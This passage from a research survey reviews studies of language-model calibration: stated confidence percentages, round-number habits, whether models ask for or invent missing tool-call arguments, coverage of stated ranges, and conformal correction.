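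Gemini's answers were also only slightly more likely to be right when it gave 100 than they were overall. On MMLU, it was right 83% of the time when it gave 100 and 82% of the time overall. The figures were 79% and 75% on the mathematics problems, and 75% and 70% on TruthfulQA. Averaged over the three tests, it gave 100 to about 72% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which makes a 100 from Gemini about as weak a signal as a 0.1 from GPT-4o.

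### Can coarse percentages still rank answers?

However, the AUROC values, between 0.74 and 0.88, mean that the models usually gave right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones, even though they used so few numbers. The hypothetical Model B earlier in the report reached 0.79 with only two percentages, because it put most of its wrong answers in the lower group. A model that most often reports 95% can do the same if it reports 80% or 70% on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

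For the two models that favour 100, though, Dai and Wang's figures don't fit together. No right answer can rank above a wrong one that already has a confidence of 100. At best, the two tie, which counts as half. For Gemini, 60% of wrong answers have that confidence, so even if it ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could be at most

$$0.40 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.72 \times 0.60 \approx 0.62$$

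Dai and Wang report 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.69, but they report 0.74. These gaps are too large to be rounding errors, so either the AUROCs or the accuracies at 100 must be wrong.

The other four models don't have this problem, because their most common percentage is 90 or 95 and they can still give higher ones. If their AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 are correct, most of the useful information is in how their percentages differ from the most common one. A reader can learn little from a single 95 from GPT-5.2, but can compare many of its percentages to find the unusually low ones and check those answers.

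### Changing the scale

If a percentage expresses an estimate, it should change when the scale does. Dai and Wang tested this by raising the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 or 60 and telling the models that this number now meant no confidence. The models adjusted fairly well to a scale from 20 to 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, their answers clustered closer to the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers spanned only 3% of the range.

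The researchers also used irregular scales with few round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five, which make up a fifth of the available values. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did 9% of the time. In these cases, the models seem to have used habitual numbers instead of following the instruction.

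Dai and Wang suggest the habit comes from how often round numbers appear in training text. In two open models, they found that multiples of five received over 92% of the probability assigned to the most likely next words. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. A model writes its answer from these probabilities, so they would favour round numbers whatever the cause.

A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results. The researchers compared scales using a ratio from signal detection theory. It measures how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to how well the model performs on the task itself. The ratio is 0 if the confidence carries no information and 1 if it captures all the available information. Averaged over the six models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B, it was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.82 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.76 on the usual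 0 to 100 scale.

All seven models did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100, by between 0.03 and 0.08. One likely reason is that models favor round numbers less on the shorter scale. On MMLU, multiples of five fell from 94% to 61% of GPT-5.2's ratings. Its ratings also became more varied, with their entropy rising from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven.

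The size of the benefit is less certain. Dai and Wang calculate the ratio by splitting answers into high and low confidence at 90% or 95% of the scale. On the usual scale, these cut-offs match the values that four models give most often, so a small shift in those values could move a large share of answers from one group to the other. The calibration error, which doesn't depend on the cut-offs, also fell for all six main models, by 0.02 to 0.04. But the gains in the ratio are suspiciously uniform across three settings for randomness in the answers, at exactly 0.03 each time for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick. Given this and the impossible AUROCs, an independent replication is desirable before anyone relies on the exact figures.

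## Do models leave a blank or fill in a value when required information is missing?

A model may or may not have learned about the features in a regression during training. In other cases, the request itself leaves out necessary information, such as when a user asks an assistant to book a flight but gives no date, or when a patient's record lacks a laboratory result. Training cannot supply the flight date, so the model should point out that it is missing or ask for it.

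Such gaps are also easier to study because an experimenter can ask the same question with and without the required fact, then measure how often a model flags a real gap and how often it flags one when nothing is missing.

### Software calls with a missing argument

Language models use other software by writing calls to it. A call names a function and gives a value for each parameter the function requires. A weather function might require a city and a date. If the user hasn't given a date, the model can ask for it or make one up.

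In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models fill in missing values, using 1,062 questions from which they had removed one required value. They gave each model four prewritten replies (a tool call, a follow-up question, a direct answer and a statement that it couldn't help) and recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability. Choosing the tool call meant accepting a value the user had never given. They also used 1,295 complete questions, where the tool call was correct. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

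| Model | Calls anyway, value missing | Asks, value missing | Asks, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 60% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 64% | 13% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 60% | 30% |

Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call almost as often when a value was missing as when the request was complete, so its calls are almost no help in judging whether the user gave enough information. Qwen 2.5 72B was five times as likely to ask a follow-up question when a value was missing, a likelihood ratio of 5. Its questions are therefore much better evidence of a gap than GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.1, which had a ratio of only 1.24. xLAM's questions were less informative than Qwen's, with a ratio of 2, because xLAM also asked about many complete requests.

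These models date from 2024, and choosing among prewritten replies is not the same as writing one. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined seven newer models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited test of tool use. In one of its categories, the user leaves out a required value, and in another, a function the model needs is unavailable. Liu and Han matched 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions and counted how often each model tried to change something, for example by placing an order or moving a file.

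GPT-5.4 acted on 83% of the complete requests and 22% of the incomplete ones. The other six models acted on 33% to 48% of the incomplete requests. Not all of these actions involved an invented value, because a model could sometimes complete another part of the request or work around the missing function.

The leaderboard's scorer skips the turn where the information is missing, so a model gets no credit for waiting to act. On the same incomplete requests, GPT-5.4 was the best of the seven models at deciding when to act but ranked sixth by official score. A developer who tunes a model to the official score therefore has little reason to train it to ask for missing information.

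In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), six models scored between 50% and 91% on 34 cases with a missing required argument. A model that scored 91% also scored 95% on cases where it had to reuse a value from earlier in the conversation, so a model can ask for missing values without ignoring the ones it has.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which a model had to complete a task and also abstain from a version of it with a single flaw. There were eight kinds of flaw, including a missing parameter. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did both for 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models did both for fewer than half.

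### Unanswerable questions and the effect of reasoning

Someone may ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Responses counted as abstentions if they avoided a definite answer, for instance by admitting ignorance or pointing out what was missing. The models abstained on nearly all the questions in one dataset of known unknowns but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing context. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

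Training a model to reason at length before answering made it worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics problems, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. The models often made up the missing facts.

Later work mostly agrees. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models from several families tended to abstain less well than their ordinary versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions paired with an image and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at a higher reasoning level. Kirichenko and colleagues had found mixed results when they varied the same setting on OpenAI's o1, so the effect may not hold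 for every model.

Models sometimes answer even when they notice that required information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the missing information. Even after they had rewarded Qwen3-30B for abstaining, it noticed the gap in 78% of the incomplete questions but abstained on only 64%. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards are the cause, because they favour definite, correct answers and most training problems have one.

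### Does stated confidence fall?

A model that answers despite missing information could still warn the user by stating low confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence in each answer. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong notes that the information might be incomplete. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They didn't delete clinical details in either experiment, although the paper's subtitle mentions missing clinical information.

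| Model | Confidence, original question | Confidence, strongest note | Confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

The notes lowered confidence by only one to four percentage points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this as a failure to register uncertainty, but steady confidence could also be appropriate, since the questions were still complete and accuracy changed by less than three points. A large drop would have shown that a model's confidence depends on wording.

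Removing the correct option is a harder test, because every remaining medical answer is wrong. Average confidence fell by 3 to 12 points for the three GPT models but rose for Llama and Mistral. These averages include cases where a model chose "insufficient information", an answer it could reasonably give with high confidence.

GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but only about 23% of its wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Counting only abstentions would miss the warning that GPT-5's lower confidence gave users. Nearly all the wrong answers from Llama and Mistral were highly confident, so users got little warning from either abstentions or confidence scores.

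The new option's label may have lowered the measured rate of abstention. The questions still contained all the clinical information, so a model that knew the right answer could have judged "insufficient information" to be false and picked the closest alternative. "None of the above" would have been a more accurate label. A more direct test would be to delete a decisive symptom or laboratory result and check whether confidence falls more than it does after deleting an irrelevant one.

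### Why required fields attract invented values

If a program requires a number for a patient's potassium level and the result is missing, a model can return a valid response only by filling in a number. Saying that the result is missing would break the format, and the program may then reject the whole response. Training may also encourage the model to fill in a value. Ross and colleagues point out that public training data for tool use contains many examples of calls and far fewer of questions or refusals.

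Instructions can have a similar effect. Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions as long as it had enough information. It then acted on 98% of complete requests, up from 83%, but also on 34% of incomplete ones, up from 22%. They gave Gemma 4 31B the opposite instruction, to ask whenever something was missing. It then acted on 29% of incomplete requests, down from 41%, and still acted on 95% of complete ones, down from 98%. Kirichenko and colleagues added a description of when to abstain to the prompt, which also increased abstentions without adding many unnecessary ones.

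These experiments changed the instructions but not the output format. To test the effect of the format, an experimenter could give a model the same incomplete records twice, once with a field that accepts only numbers and once with a field that also accepts "unknown". The test would also need complete records, to check whether the model answers "unknown" when the value is available. The medical experiment suggests that offering the option isn't enough, since no model chose it more than 38% of the time.

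*Had enough of experts?* used an especially restrictive format to ask language models to fill gaps in data tables. The study deleted values from up to three columns in each of 64 public datasets and gave the model the rest of the row, with the gap marked as missing. The prompt told the model to draw on its years of experience and return a single value in JSON, with no explanation. Some of the datasets were images stored as tables, with one pixel per column, and the paper notes that no expert could make a well-informed guess about such a column.

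One study compared four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with three standard statistical methods for filling in missing table values. The simplest method uses the column's average for numbers and its most common value for categories. Most of the models did worse than this method on categories, and some of their errors on numbers were extreme. The other two methods, one based on similar rows and the other on a random forest, consistently beat the simplest one.

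The comparison favours the statistical methods, because they could use the whole table while the language model was given only one row. Without units or a clear description, that row gave little indication of whether a column held values near 0.5 or near 5,000. "Unknown" would have been the right answer in such cases, but the format didn't allow it. The effect on later predictions was smaller. Classifiers trained on the tables filled by Llama 2 70B did better than those trained on the simple method's tables in four of five subject areas.

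### Detectable blanks and plausible numbers

Once the language model had filled these tables, readers could no longer see which values had been missing. An invented 4.1 in a column of potassium levels would look just like a measured one. An analyst can count blanks, leave them out or go back for the missing data, but wouldn't know to do this for a plausible invented number and would use it in calculations as if it were real data.

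In one of Liu and Han's test conversations, a user asked to buy 100 shares at $150 but didn't name the stock. One small model placed an order with a question mark as the stock symbol and then asked the user. GPT-5.4, when told not to ask, entered "PROM", which the simulated exchange rejected as invalid. Four other models ordered AAPL, the symbol for Apple, and the exchange accepted their orders. The user did turn out to want Apple, so the result gave no sign that the models had guessed.

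*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user wanted to add a company to a watchlist but didn't name it. The model again chose Apple, but this time the user meant Zeta Corp. The model then added Zeta and left Apple on the list. The model may use Apple as a default value, much as zero is used for coefficients, though two cases are too few to show how common this is.

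*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, penalizes an invented value less when it only causes a search to fail harmlessly than when it changes a record, even if the change goes through without an error.

A model can also fill in a value and state that it is an assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), researchers gave vague questions to AI systems that search for sources and write reports. Most often, the systems answered without mentioning that anything was missing, but some stated the assumption they were making. A stated assumption lets the user spot a wrong guess, but it is lost if software copies only the number into a table. N(0, 1) has a similar weakness, because a statistician may recognise it as a formal blank but a program will use it like any other estimate.

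Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests lack a required value. At the rates *When2Call* reports for Qwen 2.5 72B, the model would ask about 180 questions, 64 of them necessary, and make about 810 calls, 34 of them with an invented value. The 116 unnecessary questions would be a nuisance, but users would notice them at once. Finding the 34 invented values would require checking all 810 calls against the original requests.

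## How often do stated ranges contain the true value?

When a model makes up a number, a wide range around it can still warn the user that the number may be far off. Most studies measure only how often the ranges contain the true value (coverage), but for the warning to work, the ranges must also be wider on questions where the model's best guess is further off (discrimination).

### Coverage falls short of the label

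*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimate questions such as how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), so a model only has to get the order of magnitude right. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for ranges at several confidence levels. On average, the 99% ranges contained the true value 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's published score, which adds the width of each range to a penalty for the distance of a miss, implies that its failed 99% ranges were off by about three powers of ten on average, though a few extreme cases may account for much of that.

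*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, with a 95% range for each. The statistics came from a personality survey, the American health survey NHANES, international health data and job listings on Glassdoor. The researchers calculated the true values from raw data, so the models could rarely recall a published figure. The models' ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%, largely because Opus's estimates were more accurate. Its median error was about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku. Haiku also declined to answer a quarter of the questions, and its ranges rarely contained the true value even on those it answered.

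Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, also used NHANES and Glassdoor, along with the company finance database Pitchbook. Their 178 statistics combine up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Six models gave a full probability distribution for each statistic. For the best models, the true value was within two standard deviations of the model's mean for over 80% of the labour and health statistics, but within three for the same share of the finance statistics. Overall, the researchers found that the stated uncertainty was too small for health and finance but too large for labour.

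The best guesses were about as accurate as estimates from five data points. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five random records for 37% of the labour statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 74% of the health statistics. Compared with an estimate from 30 records, it was closer 9%, 51% and 38% of the time. Although this prior was weak, combining it with the five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three fields.

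*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the forecasts of 11 models on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles. Each question was about a quantity that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The share of ranges that contained it ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

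Zou and Liu asked models for 95% ranges for regression coefficients. The share of ranges that contained the true value varied from 10% to 100%, depending on the model and the dataset, but each of these percentages is based on only 6 to 10 coefficients. The table pools all 34 coefficients.

| Study | Questions | Label | Share containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 orders of magnitude | 99% | 65% on average |
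| Hobor and colleagues | 400 population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Renda and colleagues | 178 population statistics | 95% (two standard deviations) | over 80% for the best models on labour and health, less for finance |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Zou and Liu | 34 regression coefficients | 95% | Claude Opus 4.7 74%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 56%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50% |

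Models still give ranges that are too narrow when they have access to the data. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents analyse data to estimate causal effects, every model was weakest at calibrating its ranges. The typical range that missed the true value would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include it.

The figures from Hobor and colleagues are especially low. Renda and colleagues got much higher coverage on two of the same data sources, using mostly older models. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. In a sample question, Hobor and colleagues ask for a "95% confidence interval", a term that usually describes sampling error. If a survey of 5,000 people finds that 40% have smoked, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 percentage points either way. A model that interpreted the request literally would state a range this narrow even if it had little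 information about smoking rates. Renda and colleagues instead asked how certain the model was and told it to express uncertainty about the population value. They found that changing the prompt made little difference, but their direct and quantile prompts both contain that instruction.

Evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found that, with all models pooled, more reasoning widened the ranges but did not significantly improve coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, but changed by less than three points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their prompts in this experiment included background information, which gave the models more to reason about than a simple request for a statistic would.

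### Do ranges widen where the model is more wrong?

*CausalDS* warns that comparing the widths of successful and failed ranges is misleading when the comparison pools different cases. For example, models that habitually state wide ranges will supply more of the successes, so successful ranges can be wider on average even if no model widens its ranges on harder questions.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that each of the 11 models gave wider ranges where its own errors were larger, though the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models. They conclude that models have some awareness of their own uncertainty.

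However, their method could produce this pattern without such awareness, because they divide both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model answers every question with the range 50 to 150. If the truth is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0. If the truth is 10, the relative width is 10 and the relative error is 9. A model that repeats one range would therefore seem to widen its ranges where it is more wrong. Dividing the width by the model's own guess would avoid this, because a repeated range would then always have the same relative width.

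Other results from the same benchmark suggest that models don't widen their ranges enough. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched the news once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions. If they had widened their ranges to match the difficulty, coverage would have been the same in both groups. A high number of searches may therefore be a useful warning that a range is too narrow. Coverage was also lower for large quantities. For most models, it was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 and below 65% when the answer was above 100,000.

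Renda and colleagues checked whether ranking the statistics by a model's stated standard deviations gave a similar order to ranking them by its errors. It did for health, but not reliably for labour or finance, and the field mattered more than the model. Differences in units may partly explain the good result for health. The health statistics include cholesterol levels, body weight and the share of people with a disease, among other quantities. If the ranking uses raw numbers, cholesterol will have both a larger standard deviation and larger errors than a share between 0 and 1, whatever the model knows. The labour statistics appear to be mainly about salaries, so units would not improve the result in the same way.

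Zou and Liu's results allow a rough comparison between datasets. The table shows the typical error of the stated means, calculated from the total distances Zou and Liu report. Dividing this typical error by the median error, measured in stated standard deviations, gives the approximate size of the stated standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7: error | Implied standard deviation | Coverage | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: error | Implied standard deviation | Coverage |
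|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.24 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 90% |
| California (artificial prices) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% | 0.39 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Random coefficients | 0.44 | 0.32 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Breast tumours | 0.85 | 0.43 | 40% | 0.98 | 0.21 | 10% |

Claude's typical error was three and a half times as large for breast tumours as for diabetes, but the standard deviations it stated were about the same size. Gemini's stated standard deviations were largest for diabetes, where its errors were smallest. Some of the errors arise because the models describe the effect of each feature alone, while the true coefficients measure each feature's effect with the others held fixed. But a model that took this ambiguity into account should have stated more uncertainty.

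The benchmark with random coefficients comes closest to testing missing knowledge, because knowing about the features could not help. Claude stated less uncertainty there than for diabetes, and its ranges contained four of the six coefficients. The range from N(0, 1), which Claude gives when the feature names are hidden, would almost certainly have contained all six. So plausible names narrowed its ranges without giving it any relevant knowledge.

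A narrow range does even more harm when the model's best guess is a default value. On the NHANES questions about percentages, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. They suggest that models default to low figures when unsure about health statistics. If so, this is similar to how models give zero for unknown coefficients, except that 18% looks like a real estimate.

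The study supports this by comparing the models' guesses with a constant guess of 50%. The models came closer than 50% on 97.5% of the questions where the true value was below 20%, but only on 57.8% of those where it was above 50%. The high figure requires no knowledge, because a model that always answered 18% would beat 50% whenever the true value was below 34%. The 57.8% is more informative, because a model can beat 50% on those questions only by guessing above 50%, so the models recognised many common conditions as common. The models probably default to a low guess on only some of the questions, and the study doesn't report whether their ranges were wider on those.

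### What conformal correction can repair

Conformal correction uses questions with known answers to widen a model's ranges until they reach the intended coverage. In the version that Hobor and colleagues use, the analyst divides the error on each known question by the width of the stated range:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's guess and $w_i$ is the width. The analyst sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

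$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$. For every new question, the corrected range is the model's guess plus or minus $q$ times its stated width.

Suppose two models make the same guesses on nine questions about percentages, and their ranges are meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Model D always states a range 10 points wide, centred on its guess. Model E tends to state wider ranges where its errors are larger.

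| Error (points) | Model D: width | Score | Model E: width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 25 | 1.2 |

A range centred on the guess contains the true value if its score is 0.5 or less, so each model's original ranges contain it on four of the nine questions. The correction uses the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, counting from the smallest, which is 1.5 for Model D and 1.0 for Model E. Model D's corrected range is always its guess plus or minus 15 points, while Model E's extends between 4 and 25 points either way, depending on the question. For both models, the corrected ranges contain the true value on eight of the nine questions.

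The correction has fixed Model D's coverage by widening its range on every question from 10 points to 30. Because the widths are still all the same, they can't be used to identify the guess that is off by 30 points. Model E's widths still show where it is likely to be wrong, and they average only about 21 points.

The same holds in general, because the correction multiplies every width by $2q$, which keeps equal widths equal and preserves the order of the rest. Epstein and colleagues use a version that adds a constant to both ends of each range, which also preserves the order. An analyst can calculate a separate correction for each subject, as Hobor and colleagues did for each dataset, and ranges will then be wider in subjects where the model does worse. But the analyst learns which subjects those are from the known answers, not from the model's stated uncertainty.

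The method guarantees coverage only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the known ones. Corrected 95% ranges could contain the true value every time on familiar topics but much less often on obscure ones, where users most need the warning.

Hobor and colleagues typically found values of $q$ between 2 and 5, which they describe as expanding the ranges two to five times. By their formula, however, the new range extends $q$ old widths on each side of the guess, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide. This fits the low coverage of the original ranges. If errors follow a normal distribution, ranges that contain the truth 20% of the time must become nearly eight times as wide to reach 95%. Their recommended minimum of 15 known answers per group is also too low for 95% coverage, because with fewer than 19 the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

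At high confidence levels, the correction depends on a few extreme misses. For 99% ranges and 500 questions with known answers, the fifth-largest score determines how much every range widens. The correction brought the ranges in FermiEval close to 99% coverage. But GPT-4o-mini's score afterwards implies that either its ranges were dozens of powers of ten wide on average, which is too wide to be of much practical use, or its few remaining misses were off by dozens of powers of ten.

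### Truncated beliefs or a fixed sample size?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident because they ignore the tails of their own beliefs. In this theory, a model infers a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time someone asks. The slice contains a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and its position varies at random. The model then reports the limits that would be right if the slice were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is accurate, the resulting coverage is

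$$\text{coverage} = (1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

With $\beta$ at 0.65, ranges labelled 90%, 95% and 99% would contain the truth 59%, 62% and 64% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's actual figures were 63%, 59% and 64%. The fit is reasonable, but a model that ignored the requested level would also produce nearly constant coverage. The model's token probabilities provide better support. Ranges built from them contained the truth 85% to 90% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's belief was wider than the ranges it stated.

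Gong and Castro Fernandez's explanation for GPT-4o's correlations, sampling error for an assumed 100 observations, implies a different pattern. A model that uses a fixed standard deviation should give a 99% range 57% wider than its 90% range. If its errors are normally distributed and its 90% ranges have 63% coverage, coverage should rise to 71% at the 95% level and 84% at the 99% level. GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed, though FermiEval accepts only whole powers of ten, which may have hidden some widening.

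Qin and Andriushchenko's results also favour truncation on this point. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but the gap between the stated level and actual coverage grew. Under truncation, the gap would grow because coverage is always the same fraction of the stated level. If the models instead used the same too-small standard deviation at every level, and errors were normal, the gap would shrink. For a model with 78% coverage at the 90% level, it would fall from about 14 points at the 80% level to 9 points at the 95% level. However, forecasts sometimes miss by far more than a normal distribution allows, and such misses could also make the gap grow.

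Comparing widths across questions favors the fixed-sample-size explanation instead. Under truncation, a model leaves out unlikely answers but should still state wider ranges where it knows less, whereas with a fixed sample size the widths should not show this pattern. GPT-4o's repeated 0.1 and Claude's similar standard deviations across datasets look more like a fixed habit than truncation. Neither explanation has to hold for every kind of question. GPT-4o may use a familiar formula for correlations, while another model asked for an order of magnitude may ignore unlikely answers.

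Truncation also can't explain a belief centred on the wrong value, such as a guess of 18% for a health condition that affects 40% of people. Because Epstein and colleagues let $\beta$ differ from question to question, their theory can fit almost any pattern of coverage unless someone measures $\beta$ separately.

Asking the same question many times would distinguish the two accounts more clearly. Suppose a model's full belief about a percentage is normal, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. If $\beta$ is 0.65, the lower limit of its 95% range should vary between about 19 and 37 across answers, and the upper limit should move with it, between about 43 and 61. A model that reports the sampling error of 100 observations should give a range of roughly 30 to 50 every time.

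If the limits vary this way, the user can recover the full range without any known answers. Epstein and colleagues prove that as the number of answers grows, the 2.5th percentile of the lower limits and the 97.5th percentile of the upper limits approach the correct 95% range, which is about 20 to 60 here. The proof assumes that their theory is true, and they don't report testing the procedure.

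## How well do stated confidence percentages match accuracy?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could often judge whether their own answers were right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the percentage a chatbot writes can be better calibrated than the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that the written percentages were usually too high.

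Stated confidence percentages were still too high on average in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study that tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The paper reports an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Weighting its results for the separate tests by the number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, but the gap is the same 9 points.

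### Hard tests and easy tests

The gap varies a great deal between tests. The table averages the published results over the 11 models.

| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading questions | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 |
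| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. In HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the models only rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false.

The models weren't even consistently more confident on the tests where they were more accurate. They were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although they were 36 percentage points less accurate on the puzzles.

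The average for the logic puzzles also combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models each solved at least 95% of the puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, where random guessing would give 20%. The two groups differed by 59 points in average accuracy but by only 16 points in average stated confidence, which was 94% for the four and 78% for the seven. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format.

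A small model's confidence can be almost constant. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and was right on 57%. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55).

### Predicting how long someone will live

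Comparing tests is a rough way to study difficulty, since logic puzzles and reading questions differ in many other respects. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question asks at what age an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die. The model gives its best guess and estimates the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

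The researchers don't need to know when any particular man died. US life tables give the probability that a guess of age $k$ is within $r$ years:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached the minimum age also reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess can achieve. Researchers can therefore check each stated percentage against a known probability, whereas most tests only record whether the answer was right.

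When the margin was 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When the margin was 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 points between the two margins, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. This reading assumes near-optimal guesses, which most of the models made. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so it stated about 80% confidence however hard the question was. DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of 0.053, and GPT-4o had one of 0.604, so GPT-4o's confidence fell by about 4 points for every 10-point fall in the chance of success.

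The five models that their developers market as reasoning models had an average coefficient of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six, which Michael and colleagues call chat models. These coefficients and each group's average confidence imply roughly the following statements.

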